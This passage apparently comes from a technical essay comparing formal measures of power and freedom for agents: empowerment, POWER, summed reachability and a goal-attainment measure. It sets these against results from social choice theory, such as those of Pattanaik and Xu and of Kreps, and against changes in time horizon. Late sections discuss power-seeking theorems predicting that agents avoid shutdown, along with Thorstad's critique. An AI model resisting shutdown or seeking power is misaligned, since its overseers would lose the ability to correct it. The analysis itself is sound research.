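When each w is raised to the power ζ, the results sum to 1 at ζ = 1 and to less than 1 at any higher ζ. Splitting a goal therefore leaves the measure unchanged only at ζ = 1, but the reliability axiom requires ζ to be above 1. If chance splits every goal in the same way, the measure falls by ζ − 1 times the order-ζ Rényi entropy of the added detail. At ζ = 2, the fall is 1 bit for the milk and 6.64 bits for the temperature.

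The conflict arises even before the axioms have fixed the formula as a power. The first four axioms on individual power lead to a sum of some function f of the capabilities, with f(0) = 0. The reliability axiom then makes f strictly convex, so the parts of a goal always add up to less than the whole. Chance-split invariance would instead require

$$f(C) = f(wC) + f\big((1-w)C\big)$$

for every C and w, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of C. If single outcomes are the goals, replacing the reliability axiom with chance-split invariance therefore gives another uniqueness result, and the ranking it singles out is that of summed reachability.

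Heitzig and Potham point out that their formula resembles theories of choice in which people act on a weight instead of a probability. Here the weight of a probability p is p to the power ζ. At ζ = 2, splitting a certain outcome into two equally good versions, each with probability 1/2, lowers its total weight from 1 to 1/2. The economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility theory (1982) avoids this problem by applying the weight to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. But this requires ranking the outcomes from worst to best, and a list of a person's possible goals doesn't include such a ranking.

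The conflict doesn't depend on probabilities. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets 2009) ranks games by how well one player can predict the result when the other players' choices are unknown. One of its rankings, CardMin, counts the possible outcomes under the player's strategy that leaves the fewest, and a lower count is better. One of the axioms behind CardMin is a counterpart of the securing form and makes one possible outcome strictly more predictable than two. If another person decides whether to add the milk, our machine has a count of 1 when we ignore the milk and 2 when we record it.

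Bervoets describes a similar problem with restaurants. Someone has to go wherever their partner chooses. In one game the partner chooses between a Chinese and a French restaurant, and in another between five Italian restaurants. CardMin gives counts of 2 and 5, so it ranks the first game as more predictable, although in the second the person knows they will eat Italian food. Describing the outcomes by cuisine changes the counts to 2 and 1 and reverses the ranking. Bervoets concludes that the criterion ignores how diverse the outcomes are.

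### Fixing which differences count

One reply is to divide the outcomes into fixed groups, called a privileged partition, and compute every score from the groups' probabilities. A random detail within a group then doesn't affect the score, and the securing form applies only to lotteries between groups. The two conditions no longer conflict because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. The goal-attainment measure meets both conditions if each group is one goal.

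However, this works only if the modeller keeps to the groups. Suppose the list of goals contains tea and coffee, and the modeller adds black tea, milky tea, black coffee and milky coffee. At ζ = 2 the sum rises from 2 to 3 and the score from 1 bit to 1.58. If the four new goals instead replace tea and coffee, the score falls to 0, so the same extra detail can raise or lower the score.

A partition also needs a justification. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, derive one from preferences. They study rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, and treat two outcomes as equivalent for a person if that person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. Other researchers take the relevant attributes as given.

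Suppose four flatmates must share out four rooms. One of them picks a room, and a lottery assigns the other three. There are 24 possible allocations, but if the person who picks cares only about their own room, there are four relevant outcomes, any of which they can secure. The goal-attainment measure at ζ = 2 is then 2 bits. If every allocation counts as a separate outcome, each has a best chance of 1/6, and the score is log₂(24/36), or −0.58 bits. The coarse score seems right for the person who picks, but it leaves out details that matter a great deal to the other flatmates. For this reason, Basteck and Lojkine distinguish a person's freedom, which is influence over their own relevant outcomes, from their power over others, which is influence over what is relevant to other people.

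If we group our machine's outcomes by drink, someone allergic to milk scores 1 bit of power, although neither button is sure to give her something she can safely drink. If we group them only by whether they contain milk, both buttons lead to the same coin toss and her score is −1 bit. With all four outcomes separate, it is 0. Deriving the groups from a list of possible preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a single preference that distinguishes black tea from milky tea makes them separate outcomes, even if only one person in a million has it. The list also becomes an input, so the measure no longer satisfies the strongest form of goal independence, which allows it to use only the table.

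How outcomes are grouped also affects what an AI system does if it tries to increase this measure. Suppose it could add two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, that always dispense the drink without milk. At ζ = 2, this would raise the allergic person's score from 0 to 1.32 bits if the system's model includes the milk. If the model groups outcomes by drink, her score stays at 1 bit and the system has no reason to add the buttons. Heitzig and Potham say the level of detail in the system's world model could cause faults, and they warn that a model could be "convenient" but inaccurate.

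### Allowing only noise that keeps outcomes apart

The noise form contradicts the securing form only because it counts merging outcomes as processing. One could remove the contradiction by restricting the noise form to processing that never turns two different outcomes into the same one. Adding random milk still could not raise power, but ignoring the milk could. POWER and the goal-attainment measure both satisfy this restricted condition.

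The restricted condition hardly applies to noise, because it covers only cases where two different outcomes never lead to the same result, so the result always reveals the original outcome. It doesn't cover a faulty chute that sometimes drops a coffee when the person pressed the tea button, since a cup of coffee may now come from either button. The condition therefore allows such a fault to increase power.

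A better restriction would allow only even noise, which means that for each final outcome, the probabilities of reaching it from all the original outcomes add up to 1. Even noise amounts to choosing at random how to shuffle the outcomes. For example, a fault that turns half the teas into coffees and half the coffees into teas is even. Removing the milk from every cup is not, because the probabilities of ending with black tea add up to 2 (1 from black tea and 1 from milky tea) and the probabilities of ending with milky tea add up to 0.

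Even noise, which amounts to shuffling the outcomes at random, can't raise POWER with uniform rewards. Any single shuffle leaves POWER unchanged because it only renames the outcomes. When chance picks the shuffle, the best average reward over the shuffles can't exceed the average of the best rewards for each shuffle. Even noise can't raise the goal-attainment measure either. Each capability becomes no larger than a weighted average of the old capabilities, and this averaging never increases the sum when the exponent is at least 1. The securing form and this version of the noise form can therefore hold together.

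However, whether noise is even still depends on how outcomes are described. If the modeller records milk in tea but not in coffee, the fault that swaps half the drinks is no longer even, because coffee receives 1/2 from each of the three original outcomes, a total of 1.5. The condition then no longer applies to that fault, although the machine has not changed.

When the noise is even, it is also unclear how to assess a filter that takes the milk out of every cup. The filter raises the goal-attainment measure at ζ = 2 from 0 to 1 bit. If it works on only a share ε of the milky cups, the score is log₂(1 + ε²), so any improvement in the filter increases power. The complete filter adds the same bit for someone allergic to milk, someone who doesn't notice it, and someone who was hoping for it. The increase is right for the allergic person, who can now be sure of a safe tea or coffee, but the second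 person has gained nothing and the third has lost their only chance of getting milk.

### Giving up the securing form

Empowerment and summed reachability satisfy both the noise form and chance-split invariance, so anyone who drops the securing form can use either. Dropping it doesn't mean ignoring reliability altogether. Both measures satisfy two weaker conditions:

- A choice between k sure outcomes never scores lower than a choice between k lotteries.
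- It scores strictly higher if any two of the lotteries can lead to the same outcome.

For example, suppose each of two buttons gives the drink on its label three times in four and the other drink otherwise. Summed reachability is 1.5, compared with 2 for buttons that always work, and empowerment is 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit. Both are lower because the two buttons' lotteries overlap. Splitting outcomes by chance, as random milk does, doesn't change whether lotteries overlap, so unlike the securing form, these conditions don't depend on how much random detail the modeller records.

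This is bad for people who care about the detail. A machine that never adds milk is much better for someone with a milk allergy than one that adds it at random, yet both have an empowerment of 1 bit and a summed reachability of 2. An assistant that maximised either measure would have no reason to replace one machine with the other. The same problem arises for a patient choosing between two operations, each with a 50% chance of killing them, if the modeller lists the two ways of dying as separate outcomes. The patient's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if both operations always succeeded and led to different but equally good recoveries.

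A defender of these measures can answer that the allergic person and the patient lack something other than power, which a second number should measure. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets 2006) gives separate axioms for freedom of choice. In later work on predictability, Bervoets suggests comparing games first by how many strategies a player has and then by how predictable the outcomes are. Both machines have two buttons, so predictability decides between them, and the milk-free machine ranks higher when we record the milk. But the second step counts outcomes, so the problem with the Italian restaurants returns.

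*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) gives axioms under which a policy maker ranks situations by the sum of an expected valuation and a measure of freedom, which is the mutual information between players' strategies and their outcomes. If the allergic person presses each button half the time, this information is 1 bit whether or not we record the milk. Giving milky drinks a low value then lowers the total without changing the measure of freedom, which solves the problem of the milk. But the total now depends on how good each outcome is for the person, and goal independence was supposed to keep that out of a measure of power.

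## Counting options without knowing which differences matter

When chance adds milk to half the cups, empowerment stays at 1 bit. If the person, instead of chance, decides whether to add milk, they can reliably get any of four outcomes. Empowerment then rises to 2 bits, summed reachability from 2 to 4, and POWER with uniform rewards from 2/3 to 4/5. Each score rises by the same amount whether the person has a milk allergy, and so cares a great deal about the extra choice, or can't taste the difference, and so doesn't care about it.

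Economists who study freedom of choice encountered this problem in a simpler setting, where they rank menus of options whose outcomes are certain. Such a menu is a choice table without uncertainty, so any measure of power also ranks menus.

### Three conditions that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, impose three conditions on a transitive ranking of menus.

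- Indifference between no-choice situations: all menus with a single item tie.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two items ranks above a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new item to two menus never changes which of them ranks higher, or whether they tie.

They prove that only one ranking meets all three, and it orders menus by their number of items.

An example with two menus, one of tea and coffee and the other of soup and cocoa, shows why menus with the same number of options tie. Tea alone ties with soup alone, so adding coffee to both makes tea and coffee tie with soup and coffee. Coffee alone ties with cocoa alone, so adding soup to both makes soup and coffee tie with soup and cocoa. By transitivity, tea and coffee tie with soup and cocoa.

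The general proof is by induction on menu size. Suppose all menus of n items tie, and take two menus of n + 1 items. If they share an item, remove it from both. The remaining menus tie, and by independence they still tie when the item is put back. If they share nothing, replace one item of the second menu with an item from the first. The new menu shares an item with each of the originals, so it ties with both, and the originals tie with each other.

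Larger menus rank higher because strict monotonicity extends from small menus to larger ones. Tea and coffee rank above tea alone, so if we add soup to both menus, tea, coffee and soup must rank above tea and soup. By the same reasoning, adding any new item to any menu raises its ranking.

The conditions from the earlier sections give the same ranking with a shorter proof that does not use independence. Relabelling invariance makes all menus of equal size tie, because renaming the items turns one menu into another. If every extra option adds something, larger menus then rank higher. This is why empowerment, summed reachability and POWER with uniform rewards all rank menus by their number of items and disagree only about uncertain outcomes.

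### The red car

Pattanaik and Xu call the counting rule "naive". Van Hees reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004) that they regarded their own theorem as a kind of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the conditions is wrong. In their example, a menu containing only a train ties with one containing only a blue car. If we add a red car to both, independence requires a train and a red car to tie with a blue car and a red car. But someone who can choose between a train and a car surely has more choice than someone who can choose only the colour of the car.

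Pattanaik and Xu blame independence, but giving it up doesn't help a formula that uses only the table. The two menus have the same table apart from the names, so relabelling invariance produces the same tie even without independence.

The next table gives the scores, with two versions of POWER. One draws an independent reward for every option, and the other always gives both cars the same reward.

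| Menu | Empowerment | POWER, independent rewards | POWER, same reward for both cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue car | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue car, red car | 1 bit | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Train, blue car | 1 bit | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Train, blue car, red car | 1.585 bits | 3/4 | 2/3 |

In the last column, as intuition suggests, the red car adds nothing where a blue one is already available, and a train adds a lot. This happens only because the modeller chose a distribution of rewards in which colour never matters. The modeller could also choose one in which colour sometimes matters. If the two cars have independent rewards in a share q of the reward functions and the same reward in the rest, POWER for all three options is 2/3 + q/12. At q = 0.1, the red car raises the score from 0.667 to 0.675. The modeller can therefore make POWER reflect any view of how much colour matters, but has to decide on that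 view beforehand.

### Why a table can't settle which differences are irrelevant

Choice-split invariance requires that being able to choose an irrelevant detail add nothing to the score. If colour is irrelevant, for example, a choice between a blue car and a red car must score the same as a blue car alone.

1. By strict monotonicity, the dealer with two colours scores higher.
2. By choice-split invariance, we can leave colour out of that dealer's table without changing the score. The table then has a single sure outcome, "car".
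3. Leaving colour out of the other dealer's table only renames its one outcome, so relabelling invariance keeps that score the same as well.
4. Both tables now read "car for sure", so the dealers score the same, which contradicts step 1.

A measure that meets strict monotonicity and relabelling invariance must therefore treat every difference the agent can choose as relevant. The conflict depends on only a small part of strict monotonicity, since step 1 only requires that a choice between two sure outcomes score higher than a single sure outcome.

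If we require invariance under every merging of outcomes, to avoid picking out any particular detail, the measure must be constant. Just as we can merge blue and red cars into "car", we can merge cars and trains into "transport", and transport and drinks into "something happens". Every table then has one outcome, which occurs whatever the agent does, so all situations have the same feasible set and the same score.

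Forbidding only this last merger hardly helps, because any menu of three or more items can still be merged into two, the first item and "anything else". Relabelling invariance gives all two-item menus the same score, so a choice among a thousand options would score the same as a choice between two, and the measure would distinguish only between having a choice and having none.

This leaves a fixed list of irrelevant differences, which includes colour but not the difference between a car and a train. We can then sort the options into groups and count the groups without contradiction. However, a train and a red car make two groups, while a blue car and a red car make one, even though the two menus have identical tables except for the names. A formula that gives them different counts must therefore use information from outside the table, which the strongest form of goal independence forbids.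 Calling a difference irrelevant also means that nobody whose goals matter cares about it, so the list amounts to a statement about goals.

A similar result holds for reasoning about probability. If all we know is that someone travelled by train or by car, a common default is to spread the probability evenly over the possibilities. The car then gets 1/2, but it gets 2/3 if we list blue and red cars separately. Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller (2004) prove in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that a method that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers under every description can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically from its premises. They therefore require invariance only under a restricted class of redescriptions. For both probability and power, full invariance allows almost no substantive conclusions, and partial invariance requires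 someone to decide which descriptions to treat as equivalent.

### Similarity and distance

Pattanaik and Xu proposed their own repair in 2000. The modeller states which pairs of options are similar, then divides a menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar to one another. The menu's score is the number of groups. If a blue car and a red car are similar to each other but not to a train, a menu of all three scores two, the same as a menu of the train and the blue car. Lahiri showed in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) that only this rule satisfies three conditions much like the original ones, restated in terms of similarity.

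Van Hees objects to treating options as either similar or not, with nothing in between. A blue train has much more in common with a red bus than with a glass of red wine. If the modeller declares none of them similar, a menu of the train and the bus ranks equal to a menu of the train and the wine. Declaring the train and the bus similar goes too far the other way, because the bus then adds nothing to a menu that already has the train.

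Another approach, from Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993), places options on a scale and ranks menus by the range they span. Van Hees tests this on freedom of speech, with opinions arranged from left to right. Permitting only the two extreme opinions gives the same range as permitting every opinion. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10. A country that bans everything above 8 has a range of 8, so it ranks below a country that permits only the opinions at 0 and 10. Van Hees reports that Klemisch-Ahlert accepts the tie between the extremes and the full range, on the grounds that the permitted extremes mainly determine how much freedom of speech there is.

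Van Hees himself tries to repair independence using distances. In his version, if two menus tie and we add the same option to both, the menu further from that option comes out ahead, or the tie remains if the distances are equal. If one menu is already ahead, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. This version leads to a contradiction if we are indifferent between no-choice situations and measure the distance from an option to a menu by the nearest item on the menu, which seems natural. Holidays of one, two, three and four weeks can illustrate the contradiction.

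1. A menu with only the one-week holiday ties with a menu with only the four-week holiday.
2. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from the one-week holiday and one week away from the four-week holiday, so {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}.
3. Add the two-week holiday to both. It is one week away from the nearest item on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}.
4. Now start again and add the two-week holiday first. It is closer to the one-week holiday, so {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2}. Adding the three-week holiday keeps the order, so {2, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 2, 3}.

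The ranking depends on the order in which we add the options, even though the final menus are the same. Measuring distance to the farthest item leads to the same kind of contradiction. So does any weighted mixture of the nearest and farthest distances, under a slightly stronger condition and with five holidays instead of four.

Adding up a new option's distances to all the existing ones avoids the contradiction but rewards near-duplicates. Suppose a menu has options at 0 and 10 on some scale. A new option at 5 is 5 away from each, for a total of 10. An option at −0.1 is almost a copy of the one at 0, but its total is 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2, so it counts for more. Van Hees shows that requiring a near-copy never to add more than a clearly different option brings back an impossibility.

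These results don't exclude every measure of diversity. Van Hees mentions one that combines the distance to the nearest item with a weaker independence condition, and another that starts from a given list of attributes. But each needs the similarities, distances or attributes as an input. The number of weeks is an obvious scale for comparing holidays, but the transition probabilities of a general decision process don't determine whether two states are one unit apart or a hundred.

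### Whose preferences count

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected indifference between no-choice situations, the condition that all menus with only one option offer the same freedom. Under this condition, he would have as much freedom if he could only hop home from the office on one leg as if he could only walk home normally. Sen found this absurd, and argued that we can't separate how much effective freedom people have from what they prefer.

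Using the person's own preferences violates even the weakest form of goal independence. Van Hees answers that preferences matter for how valuable someone's freedom is, but not for how much of it they have. Peter Jones, a political philosopher, and Robert Sugden, an economist, took a middle position in 1982. They used the preferences that any reasonable person might have in the same situation, whether or not the actual person shares them. An option is significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Two principles seem to follow:

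- Adding a significant option increases freedom.
- Adding an insignificant option changes nothing.

These conditions contradict each other if all menus with only one option offer equal freedom and all reasonable people agree that some option is better than another. Suppose everyone would rather walk than hop. Adding walking to a menu with only hopping increases freedom, so "walk or hop" ranks above "hop". Adding hopping to a menu with only walking changes nothing, so "walk or hop" ties with "walk". But "walk" ties with "hop", so "walk or hop" would have to rank above itself.

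Each measure must violate at least one of these principles. For POWER in the next table, the reward for walking is drawn uniformly at random, and the reward for hopping is always half of that.

| Measure | Hop | Walk | Walk or hop | Principle that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 2 | Insignificant options add nothing |
| Number of options that are best for some reasonable person | 1 | 1 | 1 | Significant options add something |
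| POWER | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No-choice situations tie |

Pattanaik and Xu studied the rule in the middle row in 1998. It has two faults besides the one in the table. First, it violates even weak monotonicity. Suppose a menu has three bus routes, each of which some reasonable person would choose. If we add a free taxi that everyone prefers to the buses, the menu improves but the count falls from 3 to 1. Second, the rule doesn't solve the problem of the red car. Suppose some reasonable people prefer the train, others prefer a car, and none of them cares about colour. Both cars then tie for best among the people who prefer a car, so the menu of a train and two cars still scores 3. The count gives the intended 2 only if the modeller breaks the tie the same way for everyone, for example by assuming that they all slightly prefer blue.

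Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, start from a ranking of menus by freedom instead of a list of preferences. They call an option essential to a menu if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two menus, they pool all the options, find which are essential to the pooled menu, and count how many of those each menu contains. One can take an option to be essential if it is best for some reasonable person. The free taxi then causes no problem. It is the only essential option on the pooled menu, so the menu with the taxi beats the menu without it by 1 to 0.

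But comparing menus in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose everyone prefers the free taxi to any bus, while some people like bicycling best and others like walking best. If the taxi is unavailable, each bus route is also someone's favourite.

- Three bus routes against cycling and walking: all five options are essential, so the buses win by 3 to 2.
- Cycling and walking against the taxi: all three are essential, so cycling and walking win by 2 to 1.
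- The taxi against three bus routes: only the taxi is essential, so the taxi wins by 1 to 0.

No numerical measure can produce this ranking, because each menu in the cycle would need a higher number than the next. A second rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998, which ignores any option that everyone ranks below something on the other menu, produces the same cycle.

Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ranking of the options, with ties allowed, determines what is essential. The essential options on a menu are then those ranked highest. If all options tie, the rule just counts them. If none tie, it compares menus by their best options alone. So the rule is transitive only when it is one of the two simple approaches it was meant to improve on, or a mixture of them. The single ranking need not be the person's own preferences. Puppe and Xu also trace the rule's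 lack of information about similarity to one innocent-looking condition, that inessential options never affect a comparison, and conclude that ranking freedom requires more information than essentiality provides.

### Goals hidden in a ranking

Some measures avoid the question of whose goals matter by never mentioning goals. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proves a theorem that casts doubt on whether this is possible. He had in mind a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it later, and who may value a larger menu because their tastes could change. Take any complete and transitive ranking of finite menus with two properties:

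- Adding options never makes a menu worse.
- If an option adds nothing to a menu, it adds nothing to a larger menu that contains the first one.

Then there is a list of utility functions, which we can think of as possible future goals, such that the ranking orders menus by

$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{a \in A} U_s(a)$$

Here A is a menu and U_s(a) is the value of option a under goal s. The formula takes the value of the best option on the menu under each goal and adds these values. Up to a rescaling, this is the same as POWER, which averages the best attainable reward over a distribution of reward functions. A ranking with both properties therefore orders menus as such an average would, even if it was proposed without goals in mind.

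In several cases we can write down the hidden goals. Counting items amounts to having one goal for each item, worth 1 if the person gets exactly that item and 0 otherwise. The red car raises the count because the hidden list includes a person who wants a red car and gets nothing from a blue one. On a single scale, the range of a menu is its highest value minus its lowest, which is

$$\max_{a \in A} a + \max_{a \in A} (-a)$$

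so it has only two hidden goals, to go as far right as possible and to go as far left as possible. This explains the odd result about free speech. A ranking by range considers only the wishes of the two most extreme speakers, and someone with an opinion in the middle has no weight in it.

Grouping options by similarity fits Kreps's theorem only if, whenever A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A is also similar to C. Suppose two cups of tea are similar when their temperatures differ by at most 10 degrees. Adding a cup at 70 degrees to a menu with only a cup at 60 leaves one group. Adding it to a menu with cups at 50 and 60 raises the number of groups from one to two, because 50 and 70 are not similar. No list of goals produces this ranking, because the 70-degree cup adds nothing to the smaller menu but adds something to the larger one. The goal-attainment measure also violates the theorem's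 conditions when people make mistakes, since a longer menu can then score lower.

Kreps's theorem proves only that some list of goals would produce a given ranking, and many different lists do. It doesn't show that anyone who uses the ranking has these goals in mind. Summed reachability, with one goal per item, ranks menus exactly as POWER does with its infinitely many uniform rewards. The two differ when lotteries are involved, since summed reachability gives the plain machine and the lucky-dip machine the same score and POWER does not. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, use this kind of extra evidence by putting lotteries on the menus, and obtain the uniqueness that Kreps's setting can't provide. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, derives a similar average for a person who doesn't yet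 know which menu they will face.

Representations of this kind still can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which tastes they will have, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. The formula for V contains only the product of a goal's probability and its rewards, so halving the probability and doubling the rewards leaves every score unchanged. The same is true of POWER. For example, a modeller who believes that tea lovers are twice as common will get the same differences between menus as one who believes that they care twice as much about their drink.

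The theorem is useful for a measure of power because it shows which goals are built into a formula that doesn't include any explicitly. Counting options builds in one goal for each item the modeller happened to list, so the measure isn't neutral between goals. Someone who proposes to count options can defend those goals or propose better ones.

### Splitting the off state

Theorems about power-seeking also depend on which states are listed. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reassignments of rewards favour staying on, but this relies on models in which being switched off is a single state. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) replaces the off state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them, and nothing happens there except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep.

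Suppose an agent chooses between being switched off and entering a room with two states, in either of which it can stay for ever. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If being switched off is one state, it has a POWER of 1/2 and the room has 2/3. Each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being switched off is best for a third of the reward functions. If we instead describe being switched off as ten states that the agent can choose between, its POWER is 10/11 and it is best for ten-twelfths of the reward functions. The agent tended to avoid being switched off and now tends to seek it, although we changed only how we described being off.

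This is a choice split, as with the red car. If chance moved the agent among the ten states instead, the long-run reward would be the average of ten independent draws, and POWER would stay at 1/2.

Thorstad presents a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much the same and value them about equally, then we can infer little from the number of states about what an agent will do, including when the off state is a single state. If instead most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could keep agents from resisting shutdown by telling them about Dreamland.

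The theorem still holds, because it makes a claim about a given set of states and is true for each set. Thorstad questions the step from the theorem to a prediction about real systems. The distribution of rewards already contains all the agent's uncertainty, so an agent has no reason to consider what it would have wanted if someone had shuffled the rewards. The count of reassignments matters only if designers or training could easily have produced a shuffled reward function, which Thorstad says must be argued for, not assumed. He gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reassignments of the true moral values among these acts would favor an act other than helping her, but that is no reason to expect someone with even moderate moral motivation to harm her.

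Someone who wants to keep the prediction can take the first side of the dilemma and argue that trained systems will distinguish many ways of being on and few ways of being off. That is plausible, since a system that is on can affect the world in many ways that its training might have rewarded. But this is a claim about what training teaches a system to value, so the evidence for it has to come from studying trained systems, not from counting the states of a model.

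## Why rankings of power change with the time horizon

The result that most reward functions favour staying switched on applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, so it depends on how far ahead the agent looks as well as on the list of states. Changing the horizon can reverse a ranking even when the states stay the same, as it did for the near and far machines.

A similar pair of starting states, a fork and a lane, shows how the switching point depends on the measure. From the fork, the agent can go directly to a or b, and it stays wherever it arrives. From the lane, it must first go to c, and from there it can go to a, b or d, where it stays. The agent can reach one more final state from the lane than from the fork, but it needs an extra step.

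Over one step, empowerment is 1 bit at the fork and 0 at the lane, because an agent that starts in the lane must be in c after that step. Over two steps, empowerment is still 1 bit at the fork but log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, at the lane.

The goal-attainment measure has a discount factor instead of a cut-off. If the reliability exponent ζ is 2 and every state counts as a goal, the present state adds 1 to the sum and a state that lies t sure steps away adds γ^(2t). The sums are

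$$\text{fork: } 1 + 2\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{lane: } 1 + \gamma^2 + 3\gamma^4$$

The fork and the lane have equal power when 3γ² = 1, a discount factor of about 0.577. The fork ranks higher at lower discount factors and the lane at higher ones. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this pair of states, and the figures below come from applying the definitions directly.

| Measure | Horizon or discount factor | Fork | Lane |
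|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | one step | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Empowerment | two steps | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| Goal-attainment measure, ζ = 2 | γ = 0.5 | 0.585 bits | 0.524 bits |
| Goal-attainment measure, ζ = 2 | γ = 0.9 | 1.39 bits | 1.92 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | γ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | γ = 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.725 |

The measures switch from favouring the fork to favouring the lane at different values of γ. POWER is 2/3 at the fork and 1/2 + γ/4 at the lane, so it switches at γ = 2/3. The goal-attainment measure switches at γ = 0.577, so at γ = 0.6 it favours the lane while POWER favours the fork. The goal-attainment measure's switching point also depends on choices that seem unrelated to time. Raising ζ from 2 to 3 moves it to 0.693. Keeping ζ at 2 but counting only a, b and d as goals moves it to 0.816, because passing through c no longer adds to the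 lane's score.

Turner gives a similar case for POWER, in which an agent can go up, go down or stay where it is. Going down leads to more POWER than going up if the discount factor is near 0, and to less if it is near 1. When the discount factor is near 0, only the next move matters, so in a deterministic process with independent rewards the agent gains the most POWER by moving to the state with the most immediate successors.

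### Why no formula avoids the reversal

These reversals don't depend on the particular formulas. Suppose a measure ranks situations separately at each horizon by what the agent can bring about by then. Suppose also that at every horizon it satisfies both strict monotonicity and indifference between no-choice situations, where the second condition requires all situations with a single sure outcome to tie.

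1. At one step, the lane leads only to c, so it ties with a state that leads only to a. The fork offers a and also b, so by strict monotonicity it ranks above that state. The fork therefore ranks above the lane.
2. At two steps, the fork offers a and b, and the lane offers a, b and d. By strict monotonicity the lane ranks above the fork.

No such measure can rank the two the same way at both horizons, so the strong form of horizon robustness fails.

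The proof also works with weaker assumptions. Keeping the order from step 1 would require the fork to rank above the lane at two steps, and even weak monotonicity rules that out, because the lane offers everything the fork does. The proof also holds if we agree with Sen that some single outcomes give more freedom than others, because we can choose as c whichever state ranks lowest when it is the only outcome. A state that leads only to a then ranks at least as high as the lane, and the fork ranks above both.

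A discount factor leads to the same reversal. As γ approaches 0, POWER depends only on the choice of next state, and as γ approaches 1, it depends only on where the agent can spend its time in the long run. These limits correspond to the two steps of the proof. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if the ranking of two states reverses between the limits, the states must have equal POWER at some γ in between.

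Some rankings hold at every horizon. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems (2012)* gives a three-state example in which the state that the agent can never leave has zero empowerment at every horizon from one to five steps. Turner proves a similar result for POWER when the rewards of all states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. A state with only one possible future then has the lowest possible POWER, and a state with more than one has strictly more at every γ between 0 and 1. Changing the horizon therefore doesn't reverse a ranking between a state that offers a choice and one that doesn't. Reversals arise between states that both offer a choice, but at different times.

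### Fixing a horizon as part of the concept

One way to resolve the conflict is to treat one-step power and two-step power as different quantities, so their rankings can differ without contradicting each other.

The drawback of a finite horizon is that nothing beyond it counts. The survey *Empowerment* describes a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. With a horizon of one step, the agent's empowerment can take only five values, and an agent locked in a small room can score the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of five steps, scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells.

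Empowerment measured over a short horizon may still reflect the wider world. In the maze, Klyubin and his co-authors found that cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all the others. But this depends on the world being much the same everywhere. In an open grid with a box that the agent can see and push, empowerment rises near the box, since the agent can then change the box's position as well as its own. If the agent starts too far away to reach the box within the horizon, the box adds nothing to its empowerment. According to the survey, nobody has worked out in general when a local score reflects the whole.

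A measure of power may not settle on one value as the horizon grows. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs "an arbitrary choice of horizon" and give a case where its value depends on whether the number of steps is even. In a simple version, an agent in a hall must enter one of two rooms, and from either room it must return to the hall. From the hall, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit for any odd number of steps and 0 for any even number, so empowerment never converges. POWER converges to 7/12, because the agent spends half its time in the hall and half in the room with the higher reward.

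The horizon also has to be stated in real time, such as minutes or years, because the modeller chooses the length of a step. For example, with ζ = 2 and only a, b and d as goals, the lane ranks above the fork at γ = 0.9. If the modeller splits each step into two half-steps and keeps γ at 0.9, each original step is discounted by 0.81. That is just below 0.816, where the ranking switches, so the fork ranks higher.

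*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent, calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Discounting doesn't remove it, because "every damping introduces a time scale," which for a discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ) steps. One of the paper's proposals avoids a preset number by letting the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. If a measure of power used this horizon, age alone could reverse a ranking. An agent would have more power at the fork when young and more at the lane when older.

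### The limit of perfect patience

Instead of choosing a discount factor, we could let it approach 1. Delay then no longer reduces the value of a reward, and POWER becomes the average, over reward functions, of the best long-run average reward. The fork has a POWER of 2/3 and the lane 3/4, regardless of c.

Turner claims that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. For the fork and the lane, this is true when γ is above 2/3. The general proof relies on a limit on how fast POWER can change with γ, but that limit alone doesn't prevent two states' POWER curves from crossing infinitely many times as γ approaches 1. Turner conjectures that two different curves meet at only finitely many discount factors, which would complete the proof.

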